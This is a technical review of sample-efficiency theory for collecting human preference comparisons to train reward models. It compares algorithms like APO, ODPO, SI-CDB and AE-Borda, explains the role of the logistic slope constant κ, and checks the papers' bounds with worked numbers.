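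| Reward difference | Chance that the better response wins | Slope | Labels worth one label at a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 | 1.3 |
| 2.5 | 92% | 0.070 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 14 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 5,500 |

The inverse of the smallest slope over all possible reward differences is κ. If differences can reach 4, κ is about 57. It grows exponentially, and Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes (2026), in *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits*, point out that rewards between −5 and 5 already make it larger than 22,000. (Some papers, including Saha and Gopalan's, use κ for the smallest slope itself, so their bounds contain 1/κ.)

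Das and colleagues take the smallest slope over all weights of length up to S, rather than only the true weights. A cautious choice of S = 5 can therefore make κ 22,000 in the bound even if no real reward difference exceeds 2.5.

### Two confidence results

Das and colleagues prove a confidence set for adaptive queries. With features of length at most 1, $\theta^*$ of length at most S, a particular choice of λ and C an unspecified constant, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

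$$\|\theta^*-\hat\theta_t\|_{H_t(\hat\theta_t)} \le C\,S^{3/2}\sqrt{d\log\frac{St}{d}+\log\frac{t}{\delta}}.$$

This is the logistic counterpart of the self-normalised confidence set for linear rewards. Jun, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Confidence Bounds for the Linear Logistic Model and Applications to Bandits*, prove a sharper interval for queries fixed in advance. For any one z of length at most 1, with n the number of different feature differences queried,

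$$|z^\top(\hat\theta_T-\theta^*)| \le 3.5\,\|z\|_{H_T(\theta^*)^{-1}}\sqrt{\log\frac{2(2+n)}{\delta}}.$$

Here H has no λ. The theorem also guarantees that the learner can replace the unknown $\theta^*$ with $\hat\theta_T$ if it increases the 3.5 to 5.2.

| | Das and colleagues | Jun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | May depend on earlier labels | May not depend on the labels |
| Coverage | Every z at once | One z chosen in advance |
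| Growth of the radius with d | About √d | None |
| Bound S on the weights | Needed | Not needed |
| Minimum amount of data | None | A burn-in condition |

Only the first result is valid on adaptive data. Jun and colleagues say that they never use the version with $\hat\theta_T$ in their bandit analysis, because bandit algorithms choose arms adaptively. RAGE-GLM, their algorithm for finding the best item, works in rounds, as XY-Adaptive does, and fits the weights to each round's labels alone. As with linear rewards, the sharper interval is also valid for a rule that ranks a fixed list of pairs by their width in V, but not for a rule based on $H(\hat\theta)$.

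The burn-in condition is severe. Every queried z must satisfy

$$\|z\|^2_{H_T(\theta^*)^{-1}} \le \frac1\gamma, \qquad \gamma = d+\log\frac{6(2+n)}{\delta}.$$

The squared widths of the queries, each multiplied by its slope, sum to d. No slope exceeds 1/4, so the squared widths sum to at least 4d, and with T labels the largest is at least 4d/T. The condition therefore requires at least 4dγ labels. For 8 features, 100 different pairs and δ = 5%, that is about 560 labels. For 768 features it is 2.4 million, even if both options in every pair are equally likely to win.

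Zhao and Jun, one of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, restate the theorem with 2.4 instead of 3.5 but a γ about a hundred times larger. This changes the two minimums to 45,000 and more than 270 million labels. No realistic project could therefore use the sharper interval at the scale of a language model's features, while the adaptive interval has a radius of at least 44 times an unknown constant for 10,000 labels and S = 1.

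### Where κ went, and where it stayed

Early analyses of logistic bandits treated the curve as if it were all as flat as its flattest part. An error of ε in a probability can then mean an error of κε in the reward. Filippi and others used this approach in 2010, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues trace a regret bound of order κ√T to it. The intervals that Li, Lu and Zhou proved in 2017 had widths proportional to $\kappa\|z\|_{V^{-1}}$. According to Jun and colleagues, they also required the smallest eigenvalue of V to be of order d²κ⁴, and κ⁴ is about ten million when κ is 57.

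In 2020 Faury and colleagues used the self-concordance of the logistic curve, which means that its slope changes by at most a factor of e when the reward difference changes by 1. If the estimate is reasonably close, H at the estimate is therefore a fair substitute for H at the truth. The learner can then measure each query's information using the slope at that query instead of the smallest slope, which removes κ from the leading term of the regret and leaves d√T. Later work by Abeille and others in 2021 and Faury and others in 2022 achieved regret of order √(T/κ), which shrinks as κ grows. Lee, Yun and Jun (2023) derived confidence sets from regret bounds for online learners, and Das and colleagues extended their result to obtain the adaptive set above.

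Suppose the learner collects 100 labels comparing responses A and D, whose rewards differ by 2.5, and 100 comparing B and C, whose rewards differ by 0.1. The largest difference, 2.5, gives κ = 14.

| Scale of the error in the reward difference | A against D | B against C |
|---|---|---|
| Width in V times κ/2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Width in V times √κ | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Width in H | 0.38 | 0.20 |

The first row multiplies by the noise scale of 1/2 and the worst slope. The second also accounts for the low variance of labels on a flat stretch. The third uses each pair's own slope and gives the actual standard errors for large samples.

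κ still matters for A against D, because H contains that pair's small slope. The logistic bandit results lose κ because they measure regret in probabilities, with a yes as the payoff. Where the logistic curve is flat, reward differences are hard to measure, but errors in them barely change the win probability. With 100 labels on a pair whose rewards differ by 4, the standard error is 0.75 for the reward difference but only 0.013 for the win probability. At a tie, the two standard errors are 0.20 and 0.05.

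Das and colleagues measure the suboptimality gap in rewards. Their proof uses the fact that H is at least V/κ, so any width in H is at most √κ times the width in V. The gap is then at most of order $S^{3/2}d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, up to logarithms. They believe the √κ is unavoidable when the loss is measured in rewards, but they don't prove it.

The √κ is unavoidable if the aim is to measure every reward difference. Measuring a difference of 4 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 5,700 labels, compared with 400 when the two rewards are equal. But choosing the best response only requires knowing which response is better, and with a difference of 4, the majority of 100 labels would practically never favour the worse one. The argument from reward units therefore doesn't settle whether a better query rule could achieve a small suboptimality gap without the √κ.

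For identifying the best arm at fixed confidence, the part of RAGE-GLM's label count that grows with log(1/δ) does not depend on κ, but an additional term does. Jun and colleagues prove a lower bound showing that some problems make such a term necessary. On some problems, the number of labels must grow exponentially with d even though the gaps are large, which never happens with linear rewards.

### Regret when users see two responses

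A contextual dueling bandit is the comparison version of the linear bandit. In each round the learner receives a prompt with K responses, shows two of them and observes which one wins. Its regret for the round is the best response's reward minus the average reward of the two it showed. Showing A and D costs 1.25 and showing A and B costs 0.5. Showing A twice costs nothing, but its z is zero, so the label carries no information. (Some papers use weak regret, which counts only the better of the two, so any pair that includes A is free.)

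Saha and Gopalan give an algorithm for this problem called Maximum-Informative-Pair, and Saha (2021), in *Optimal Algorithms for Stochastic Contextual Preference Bandits*, extends the setting to queries in which the labeller names the winner of a larger subset. Maximum-Informative-Pair starts with $t_0$ random pairs. After that it keeps the promising responses, meaning those whose optimistic score against every other response is positive:

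$$(x-y)^\top\hat\theta + \eta\,\|x-y\|_{V^{-1}} > 0 \quad\text{for every other } y.$$

Here x and y are the feature vectors of two responses and η is the confidence radius. Among the promising responses, the learner shows the pair with the largest $\|x-y\|_{V^{-1}}$.

This last step is pure exploration, since it ignores how good the two responses look. The theorem nevertheless concerns cumulative regret, and the proof depends on the promising set. If the confidence set holds, the best response $x^*$ is promising. Any other promising response $x_t$ trails $x^*$ by less than $2\eta\|x^*-x_t\|_{V^{-1}}$, or its optimistic score against $x^*$ would not be positive. The learner chose the widest pair from a set containing both, so this is at most 2η times the width of the pair it showed. The regret of each round is therefore at most 2η times the width of its query, and the elliptical potential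 lemma gives

$$R_T \le t_0 + 2\eta\sqrt{2dT\log\frac{4t_0+T}{d}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\kappa}{2}\sqrt{\frac d2\log\Big(1+\frac{2T}{d}\Big)+\log\frac1\delta}.$$

The regret is of order κd√T, up to logarithmic factors. If the learner chose the widest pair among all the responses, both could be bad, and the proof would fail.

Saha and Gopalan treat κ as a constant, but for weights of length 1 their definition covers reward differences up to 4, so κ is 57. With two features, T = 10,000 and δ = 5%, their regret bound is about 115,000 even without $t_0$, but the regret can't exceed 20,000. The random phase is also long. It has to continue until the smallest eigenvalue of V is at least 1, and the formula for $t_0$ grows at least like d³, which is about 450 million for 768 features. If a feature depends only on the prompt, that eigenvalue stays at zero however many random queries are made.

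Their second algorithm works in stages and has regret of order √(dT log K), close to their lower bound of order √(dT). It uses ideas from an algorithm by Li, Lu and Zhou. Jun and colleagues report a flaw in how that earlier algorithm groups its samples, which invalidates its regret bound, so the proof for duels needs to be checked for the same flaw.

### Good responses make for close comparisons

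A learner with low dueling regret eventually compares nearly optimal responses with each other. These responses have similar rewards, so the slope is near 1/4 no matter how large κ is. *Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this observation as a theorem.

Their algorithm, SI-CDB, fits a reward function $r_1$ by maximum likelihood and takes the response a that it ranks highest. It then looks at every reward function r that fits the labels nearly as well, and chooses a second response b and a function r together to maximise

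$$r_1(b) + 2\big[(r_1(a)-r_1(b))-(r(a)-r(b))\big].$$

The first term favours a response with a high estimated reward, and the second favours one that might do much better against $a$ than $r_1$ predicts. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) also pairs a greedy first choice with an optimistic second one, partly because the learner then examines only K − 1 pairs instead of all of them.

Call the maximising function $r_2$. The coefficients make the regret of the two responses together at most the error of $r_1$ plus twice the error of $r_2$, with both errors measured on the pair that the learner shows. The reward difference between the two responses can't exceed their combined regret. So when both errors are small, the pair is a near-tie and its label is informative. The proof counts the remaining rounds separately. For linear rewards between −S and S, the regret is, up to constants and logarithms,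 at most

$$d\sqrt{ST} + d^2S^2\kappa^2.$$

The exponential factor no longer multiplies √T, but the second term is "lower-order" only when T is very large. With 8 features, S = 2 and κ = 57, the second term is about 820,000. If we ignore constants and logarithms, it exceeds the first term until T reaches about five billion, and the older bound of κd√T is smaller than the new one up to roughly three million comparisons.

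Ben Yahmed and colleagues reach a similar result with an algorithm called GINOP. It chooses both responses in a single step, maximising the sum of their estimated rewards plus the uncertainty about their difference. That uncertainty is zero for two identical responses, so the rule discourages pairing a response with itself. The leftover term grows with κ times a problem-dependent quantity. SI-CDB's proof uses the localised eluder dimension, which measures how often a function can fit all past data and still be wrong about the next query. Ben Yahmed and colleagues criticise this measure, arguing that the theorem by Bakhtiari and others that introduced it has a regret term that grows linearly in T for generalised linear models. This objection doesn't seem to affect SI-CDB's linear bound, because Zhang and colleagues directly bound the number of rounds with large errors.

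Both papers measure regret in rewards, and neither regret bound has κ in its leading term. Dividing either bound by T gives a bound on simple regret averaged over random prompts, which also has no κ in its leading term. Measuring in rewards therefore can't by itself explain the √κ in Das and colleagues' bound. The √κ might still be necessary for the suboptimality gap, which is measured only at the worst prompt.

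Like other low-regret learners, a dueling learner soon stops collecting labels on mediocre responses. Showing B and C adds 1.05 to the regret, but the slope there is 0.249, so a label on that pair is almost as informative as a label at a tie with a feature difference of the same length.

### The best response from a fixed number of comparisons

Some fixed-budget guarantees for comparisons follow directly from the ones for scores. We can treat each response as an arm, where each trial compares it with another response picked at random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the response with the highest reward also has the highest chance of winning a trial. Each trial's outcome is 1 for a win or 0 for a loss, so the guarantee for Successive Rejects applies with noise scale 1/2.

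For A to D, the chances of winning are 80%, 54%, 51% and 15%. About 270 comparisons then guarantee an error probability below 5%, compared with 80 scores with noise of scale 1. The scheme wastes labels because it ignores what each comparison reveals about the opponent. It also doesn't use features. Das and colleagues object that a random opponent often loses so predictably that the label provides little information.

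Das and colleagues' bound gives a guarantee that does use them. Suppose every prompt has a single best response, and let Δ be the smallest gap at any prompt. The suboptimality gap is then either zero or at least Δ, so once their bound falls below Δ the learner has found the best response to every prompt. Their query rule doesn't depend on δ, so we can solve the bound for δ. The probability of an error on any prompt is at most roughly

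$$\exp\Big(d\log T - \frac{c\,T\Delta^2}{S^3\kappa\,d\log T}\Big)$$

for some constant c. With 8 features, S = 2, κ = 57 and Δ = 0.2, the bound gives no information until T passes about 700,000, even before counting the constant and the logarithms.

Simulations cover much smaller budgets. PARWiS, a method by Sheth and Rajkumar, ranks items using a random walk that tends to move from losers to winners. It makes K − 1 comparisons to build a first ranking, then repeatedly compares the pair whose result could change the ranking most. In *PARWiS*, Bhandari (2026) tested the method on 20 items with 40, 60 and 80 comparisons, with 30 runs per setting. The labels were simulated, for example from average ratings of jokes in the Jester dataset. The table gives the share of runs that found the best joke. Double Thompson sampling is a dueling method designed for low regret.

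| Method | 40 comparisons | 60 comparisons | 80 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARWiS | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Double Thompson sampling | 17% | 23% | 47% |
| Random pairs | 3% | 0% | 7% |

PARWiS is clearly better with 40 comparisons, but doubling the budget didn't improve it. On synthetic items its success rate was also 47% at every budget, and on films, where the best item beats the second only 53% of the time, it was always 17%. The average true rank of the item it recommended didn't change either. Either the method stops learning after 40 comparisons or the implementation has a fault. Bhandari also tried a version that uses item features. It did no better on the synthetic items, but those features were random vectors with no stated connection to the items' scores.

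The jokes are an easy problem, since the best one beats the second about 81% of the time. A knockout tournament with best-of-three matches needs at most 57 comparisons for 20 jokes. The best joke wins each match at least 90% of the time and plays at most five, so it wins the tournament at least 60% of the time. PARWiS's 47% comes from only 30 runs and has a standard error of nine percentage points, so the difference between the two methods could be luck. Bhandari cites earlier experiments in which PARWiS beat SELECT, a knockout method, but didn't include SELECT in the new experiments.

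## Why do the theorems favour the most uncertain pair?

Das and colleagues prove their bound for the worst prompt, of order $S^{3/2}d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, for an algorithm called Active Preference Optimization (APO), which always queries the pair whose reward difference is least certain. Several other methods for collecting preferences use the same rule or a similar one, and most of their guarantees follow from one short argument.

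### Active Preference Optimization step by step

APO needs a fixed pool of prompts, each with its K responses, and starts from the estimate $\hat\theta_1 = 0$. It chooses and uses label t as follows.

1. For every prompt, compute the width $\|z\|_{H_t(\hat\theta_t)^{-1}}$ of every pair of responses and note the widest pair.
2. Take the prompt whose widest pair is the widest of all, and show that pair to a labeller.
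3. Refit the weights by maximum likelihood to all the labels so far, allowing only weights of length at most S.
4. Recompute H, because the new estimate changes the slope that weights each earlier query.

After the last label, APO averages its T estimates into $\bar\theta$. For each prompt it recommends the response with the highest reward under $\bar\theta$.

The estimated rewards affect the choice of query only through the slopes in H, so APO does not favour a pair of excellent responses over a pair of terrible ones. Before any labels arrive, H is λI, so APO first queries the pair with the longest feature difference in the pool.

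### From the widest pair to a small loss

Take any prompt, and let z be the features of its best response minus the features of the response that APO recommends. The loss at this prompt is $z^\top\theta^*$. The recommended response has the highest estimated reward, so $z^\top\bar\theta$ is at most zero, and subtracting it can only increase the loss:

$$z^\top\theta^* \le z^\top(\theta^*-\bar\theta) = \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T z^\top(\theta^*-\hat\theta_t).$$

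The theorems assume that the reward is linear in known features and that whoever uses the reward model picks the top-scoring response. A language model trained against the reward model does this only approximately.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each term in the sum is at most a radius times a width:

$$z^\top(\theta^*-\hat\theta_t) \le \|\theta^*-\hat\theta_t\|_{H_t(\hat\theta_t)}\,\|z\|_{H_t(\hat\theta_t)^{-1}}.$$

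The confidence set for adaptive comparisons has a radius of at most some $\beta_T$. This bound requires the Bradley–Terry model, weights bounded by S, and label noise that has mean zero given the past.

At step t, APO asked about the widest pair in the pool, so the width of z is at most the width $w_t$ of that pair. This assumes that both responses were in the pool, which is a strong premise for language models. A model in training writes new responses to new prompts, and a pair from outside the pool can be far wider than any pair in it.

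It remains to show that the queried widths are small on average. As before, each $w_t$ is at most √κ times the corresponding width in V, and the potential lemma bounds the sum of the squared widths in V. So

$$\text{loss at any prompt} \;\le\; \beta_T\cdot\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T w_t \;\le\; \beta_T\sqrt{\frac{2\kappa d}{T}\log\Big(1+\frac{T}{\lambda\kappa d}\Big)}.$$

This last step needs bounded features and a finite κ. (The few early widths that exceed 1 when λ is small only add a term of order 1/T.)

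The proof relies on averaging all the estimates, even the poor early ones, because a new estimate can lower the slopes at old queries and make widths grow again. A small width halfway through therefore doesn't guarantee a small one at the end. Widths in V can only shrink, so a learner that ranks pairs by V can use its final estimate.

The argument proves more than Das and colleagues claim for it. Only the first line depends on z involving the best response, so the same bound applies to the error in every reward difference in the pool. If the bound is 0.3, the reward model correctly orders every pair whose true difference exceeds 0.3, including pairs of mediocre responses. This is much closer to what we need from a reward model than a small suboptimality gap.

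Despite the word "active", the theorem also gives no reason to adapt the questions to the answers. Das and colleagues point out that the guarantee still holds if the learner ranks pairs by their width in V, which they do in their practical version because it takes less computation. Such a learner can fix all its questions in advance. The theorem does support covering every direction that some pair in the pool points in. Choosing the widest pair does this efficiently because it increases the determinant of V most, so the rule greedily builds a D-optimal design, one question at a time.

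### One rare prompt among 10,000

Das and colleagues' case against random selection, which the first section introduced, has two features and N prompts with two responses each. Writing z for the better response minus the worse one, they set

$$\theta^* = \alpha\Big(\frac12,\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big), \qquad z_{\text{common}} = (1,0), \qquad z_{\text{rare}} = \Big(-\frac12,\frac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big).$$

All prompts but one have the same feature difference. The reward difference is α/2 at every prompt, so with $\alpha = 2\log(N-1)$ the better response wins each comparison with probability 1 − 1/N.

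Suppose a learner draws T prompts at random. With probability at least 1 − 2T/N, it draws only common prompts and every label favours the better response. For N = 10,000 and T = 1,000, the exact probability is 82%. These labels show that the first feature is good but contain no information about the second, so the best-fitting weights of length α are (α, 0). The reward model then picks the better response at every common prompt, but picks the worse one at the rare prompt, where the better response has less of the first feature. For instance, the first feature might be thoroughness, and the rare prompt a question that deserves a one-word answer.

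For N = 10,000, the loss at the rare prompt is log 9,999, or about 9.2, but the average loss over all the prompts is about 0.0009. A cleverer rule would therefore barely reduce the average loss.

The loss that Das and colleagues call constant stays constant only while T is well below N. In a fixed pool, random selection finds the rare prompt with 95% probability within about 3N labels, and one label for that prompt is normally enough to correct the estimate. The result therefore shows that for every budget there is a pool large enough to make random selection fail, not that random selection keeps failing on any particular problem as the budget grows.

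How does APO's own guarantee do on this example? The weights may have length up to α, so the bound has to allow for reward differences up to α, where the inverse slope of the logistic curve is about $e^\alpha$, or $(N-1)^2$. That makes κ about 100 million for N = 10,000. Even with the unspecified constant set to 1 and δ = 5%, the bound stays above 9.2, the largest possible loss here, until T reaches about 40 trillion. By then random selection would have found the rare prompt long ago. The two theorems therefore never establish that APO beats random selection on the example meant to separate them. (Strictly, this $\theta^*$ also violates the assumption, behind APO's bound, that the weights sum to zero. Adding a third feature would fix that.)

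APO itself does very well on the example. All the feature differences have length 1, so every pair is equally uncertain at first, and the first question almost certainly goes to a common prompt. That label slightly reduces the uncertainty in the common direction, which leaves the rare prompt's pair as the most uncertain, so APO selects it second. The next estimate is almost always exactly $\theta^*$, because the construction is symmetrical and APO is given the length of $\theta^*$. After four labels, even the averaged estimate gets every prompt right.

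The rule works in this example, although its bound doesn't explain why. Many simpler rules would also work. Since 9,999 prompts have identical feature differences, a learner could group the duplicates and draw at random from the groups, which would find the rare prompt within a few labels. The example therefore supports covering the distinct feature differences, and choosing the most uncertain pair is one way to do that.

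Before collecting any labels, a learner can calculate how much coverage random selection would lose. It treats all labels as equally informative, computes V for uniform random selection, and finds the largest prediction variance over all pairs. By the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, the lowest possible value of this maximum is d. Dividing the value for random selection by d gives how many times as many labels random selection needs as the optimal design to measure its worst-measured pair equally well.

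| Pool | Largest variance, random selection | Best possible | Extra labels for random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare prompt among 10,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 5,000 times as many |
| Responses A to D | 2.97 | 2 | 1.5 times as many |

For A to D, the optimal design splits the labels equally between A against D and B against C, the same two pairs that the widest-interval rule picked first in the opening section. Random selection isn't much worse in this case. We would need to test a real pool to know whether it is more like the first row or the second.

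Passively collected data can also work very well. *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen and Tan, 2024) analyses a fixed dataset of $n$ comparisons and gives an algorithm whose simple regret shrinks like $\exp(-n/H)$, up to a constant in the exponent, which is eventually far faster than $1/\sqrt n$. Here $H$ is a measure of difficulty that depends on the gaps, not the weighted design matrix. No algorithm can achieve this rate if the dataset leaves out a direction that matters, as in the rare-prompt example, but the result shows that passive collection doesn't by itself cause a constant loss.

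The abstract of the version of APO published in 2025 begins with a different negative result, in which Das and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d/√T when the action set is a d-dimensional hypercube. APO matches this bound up to a logarithmic factor and a constant involving κ. This is better evidence for the algorithm than the rare-prompt example because it compares two rates as T grows. However, a hypercube has $2^d$ corners, while a prompt usually comes with only a handful of responses.

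### Asking only when the width exceeds a threshold

APO picks its prompts from a pool. A deployed assistant has to take prompts as they arrive, and can only decide whether to request a label for each one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) studies this case with an algorithm called APPO.

When a prompt arrives, APPO draws one response uniformly at random. It then picks the response with the highest upper confidence bound on its reward relative to the random one. If the width of this pair is at most a threshold Γ, APPO shows both responses, requests no label and does not update its estimate. Otherwise, it requests a label.

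The threshold Γ has to be low enough that the algorithm never makes a mistake in a round where it skips the label. Suppose the confidence set with radius β contains the true parameter. As with LinUCB, the regret of y is at most 2β times the width, so in a round without a label it is at most 2βΓ. Let Δ be the smallest nonzero gap between a best response and any other response to the same prompt. A response's regret is either zero or at least Δ, so if 2βΓ is below Δ, the regret of y in a round without a label must be zero.

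The number of labels follows from the potential lemma. If n labelled pairs are each wider than Γ, their squared widths sum to more than nΓ², while the lemma limits the sum to about d, up to logarithms. So n is at most of order d/Γ². The radius is of order κ√d, which requires Γ to be about Δ/(κ√d), and the label count becomes

$$n \lesssim \frac{\kappa^2d^2}{\Delta^2}.$$

Ji and colleagues state this bound on the number of labels as d²/Δ², treating κ as a constant. It doesn't depend on T, the number of prompts, so it stays the same as more prompts arrive. With 8 features and Δ = 0.2, d²/Δ² is 1,600. Including κ² for κ = 57 raises that to 5.2 million, before constants and logarithms.

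The counting argument doesn't cover the algorithm as written. The algorithm checks the width of the pair containing y, but if that pair is wide, it replaces y with a response drawn from its current policy and requests a label for the new pair. The new pair may be narrower than Γ, or even consist of the same response twice. Requesting a label for the original pair would fix this, and the regret on labelled rounds would then follow from the usual optimistic argument.

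The larger difficulty is that the learner needs to know Δ to set Γ. Ji and colleagues suggest a grid search, but each value on the grid would have to be tested on real labels. With many prompts, Δ is also likely to be tiny, because it is the smallest gap across all of them, and a single prompt with two almost equally good answers can make the label count very large. The regret is also a lenient measure, since it counts only y and not the random response that the user also sees. For language models, Ji and colleagues replace the width with the size of the predicted reward difference, and they acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover this version.

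### Updating the estimate once per label

APO refits its weights to all the data after every label, so the total computing time grows like T² log T. Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline*, keep the widest-pair rule but process each label only once. After label t the estimate moves by a single step,

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \Pi\Big[\tilde\theta_t - \eta\,\tilde H_t^{-1}\big(\sigma(z_t^\top\tilde\theta_t)-y_t\big)z_t\Big],$$

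where η is a step size and Π moves the result back to the nearest allowed weights. The bracket $\sigma(z_t^\top\tilde\theta_t)-y_t$ is the prediction error. If the model gave the first response a 90% chance and the labeller chose the second, the estimate moves against $z_t$, and it moves furthest in directions that the learner has asked little about, because of the inverse matrix.

The matrix H also changes only once per label, when it gains the term $\sigma'(z_t^\top\tilde\theta_{t+1})\,z_tz_t^\top$. The learner computes the slope at the estimate just after the label and never revises it. Total time then grows in proportion to T, and storage grows with d but not with T. A full matrix for 4,096 features has 16.8 million entries, and the experiments use an approximation that avoids computing it. Fixing the slopes also prevents the widths from growing again, so the last estimate would satisfy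 the same bound as the average that Li and colleagues use.

Their guarantee is of order $d\sqrt{\kappa/T}$, the same rate as APO's, and the proof needs a confidence set for the one-pass estimate instead of the maximum-likelihood one. That confidence set comes with a startling value of λ:

$$\lambda = 84\sqrt2\,\eta\,(dL^2+SL^3), \qquad \eta = \tfrac12\log2+SL+1,$$

where L is the largest length of a response's feature vector. For 4,096 features and S = L = 1, this is about 1.1 million. APO's theorem sets λ to 1/64 when S = 1.

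The value of λ affects which pairs the learner queries. With L = 1, one label adds at most 1 to H in any direction, which is negligible next to a million. Suppose the longest feature difference has length 2, and a second pair points in a perpendicular direction with a squared length 1% smaller. The learner would query the first pair at least 11,500 times before it queried the second. With λ = 1/64, it would normally switch after one label. No sensible project would use the larger value, so the proven guarantee does not cover the usable algorithm here, even though the query rule is the same.

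Li and colleagues define the loss as an average over prompts, whereas Das and colleagues use the maximum. Li and colleagues also cite the rare-prompt result as evidence that random selection may fail to reduce the loss. But under their own definition, with all prompts equally likely, random selection has a loss of only 0.0009 on that example when N = 10,000.

### Choosing the questions before any label arrives

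If the guarantee doesn't depend on adapting to the answers, the learner may as well choose an optimal set of questions in advance. Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024) do this in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF* with an algorithm called ODPO. They consider it unrealistic to get feedback from human labellers after every label. They also prefer minimising worst-prompt simple regret to identifying the best response, because the gap between two responses can be arbitrarily small.

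ODPO first lists the feature differences of all pairs in the pool and computes an approximately G-optimal design π over them. It then requests about $T\pi_z$ labels for each pair z, fits the weights once by maximum likelihood, and recommends the top-scoring response to each prompt. The proof again bounds the loss by a radius times a width. APO's proof shows that the queried widths are small on average and that no other pair is wider, whereas ODPO's allocation minimises the largest width directly. With an exactly optimal design, that width is about √(d/T) by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. Multiplying it by a radius of order √d gives a loss of order d/√T.

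This rate doesn't include κ because Scheid and colleagues assume that the weights and all the features have length at most 1. Reward differences then never exceed 2, so κ is at most 9.5, and no response beats another more than 88% of the time. If real preferences are more lopsided than that, κ reappears in the rate.

They also prove that no learner can do better than

$$\frac{e^{-5}\,d}{4\sqrt T}$$

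on every problem, for d ≥ 16 and T ≥ d². The two bounds match in d and T up to a logarithm, though hardly in size. With 16 features and 10,000 labels, the lower bound is 0.00027 and the upper bound on the expected loss is 15.6, although the loss can't exceed 2. The upper bound first drops below 2 at about 940,000 labels. The upper bound also requires T ≥ d², which is 590,000 labels for 768 features and 16.8 million for 4,096.

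Part of the excess is unnecessary. ODPO fixes its questions in advance, but its proof uses the kind of confidence radius used for adaptive data, which grows like √d. With noisy scores and a pool of M pairs, fixed-design confidence intervals that hold for all the pairs at once would give a loss of order $\sqrt{d\log M/T}$. For a million pairs, log M is about 14, so this loss is much smaller than d/√T when d is in the hundreds. Comparison labels allow the same improvement after the burn-in period from the previous section. The lower bound doesn't rule this out for ordinary pools, because it concerns the worst-case collection of responses, which can be arbitrarily large.

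The learner needs to see the whole pool first. Scheid and colleagues show that if prompts arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order, and the learner must choose a pair from each as it arrives, no algorithm can make the worst-prompt loss go to zero on every sequence. Suppose every prompt except the last offers responses that differ only in the first feature, and the last prompt depends on the second. The learner gets only one label about the second feature, however large T is. As with the rare prompt, the loss on that one prompt keeps the worst-prompt loss from going to zero.

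A design built from V also does not account for labels on lopsided pairs carrying less information. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) therefore uses a D-optimal design based on the logistic information matrix, and chooses the labeller together with the conversation. That matrix depends on $\theta^*$, so the learner has to estimate the rewards before it can compute the design. The logistic slopes lie between 1/κ and 1/4, so a G-optimal design for V, which ignores them, has a largest variance at most κ/4 times the best achievable. That factor is 2.4 under Scheid and colleagues' assumptions. With κ = 22,000 it could be 5,500, which would make estimating the slopes worthwhile.

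As a compromise, Scheid and colleagues suggest sending labellers a batch of pairs and using the answers to choose the next batch. The algorithm in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) collects T pairs in about log T batches and selects the pairs in each batch by a greedy D-optimal design. For λ above 1, the greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value of the design criterion, so computing the exact optimum is unnecessary.

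Precomputed designs can also be used with methods that have no separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model π directly on comparisons. Its implied reward for response $a$ to prompt $x$ is proportional to $\log\pi(a\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid x)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training. The difference between two such rewards is the predicted log odds that a labeller prefers the first response. These log odds are not linear in the model's weights, so *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), by Kveton and colleagues, linearises the DPO objective at the network's last layer. It then uses a D-optimal design to pick the n most informative of N data points, to keep the errors in the log odds small.

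The same method can be used to collect new labels or to select a subset of existing feedback. Selecting a subset saves training time, but the labels have already been paid for. Zhao and Jun describe the guarantee as a worst-case bound on the error in the log odds. Like the theorems about reward models, it assumes that the features are fixed, although training usually changes them.

### Comparing with a random response

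All the rules so far rely on the logistic model to link a comparison to two rewards. In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) turn comparisons back into scores by drawing each opponent uniformly at random from the responses to the same prompt, as in the previous section's scheme. They call a response's chance of winning its Borda score. The theory of noisy scores then applies directly.

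Their algorithm, AE-Borda, estimates the scores by kernel ridge regression. For each prompt, it computes the highest upper bound and the highest lower bound among the responses, then selects the prompt where these two are furthest apart. It compares the response with the highest upper bound on that prompt with a random one. AE-Borda therefore selects prompts where the value of the best response is uncertain. It wouldn't select a prompt just because the order of two clearly bad responses is uncertain, whereas APO might well compare those two. For each prompt, AE-Borda finally recommends the response that reached the highest lower bound at any time.

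With a linear kernel, the loss at the worst prompt is at most of order $L_1d\log T/\sqrt T$. The constant $L_1$ converts errors in Borda scores into errors in rewards. It can be as large as κ for logistic preferences, which is why Das and colleagues consider their √κ an improvement. A squared-exponential kernel allows many more reward functions but replaces $d\log T$ with $(\log T)^{d+1}$. For 8 features and 10,000 labels, that makes the bound about 5 million, ignoring constants.

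Das and colleagues object mainly to the assumption that the reward and the Borda score belong to the same class of functions. This generally fails for linear functions, as the four responses A to D show. D's features are −2 times B's. B beats a random one of the other three about 54% of the time, so even if we measure linear scores from 50%, D should win about 43% of the time, but it wins only 15%. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than the usual one. They checked it numerically on random functions from their synthetic experiments and found that the Borda score was almost always at least as smooth as the reward, but that isn't evidence about language-model features.

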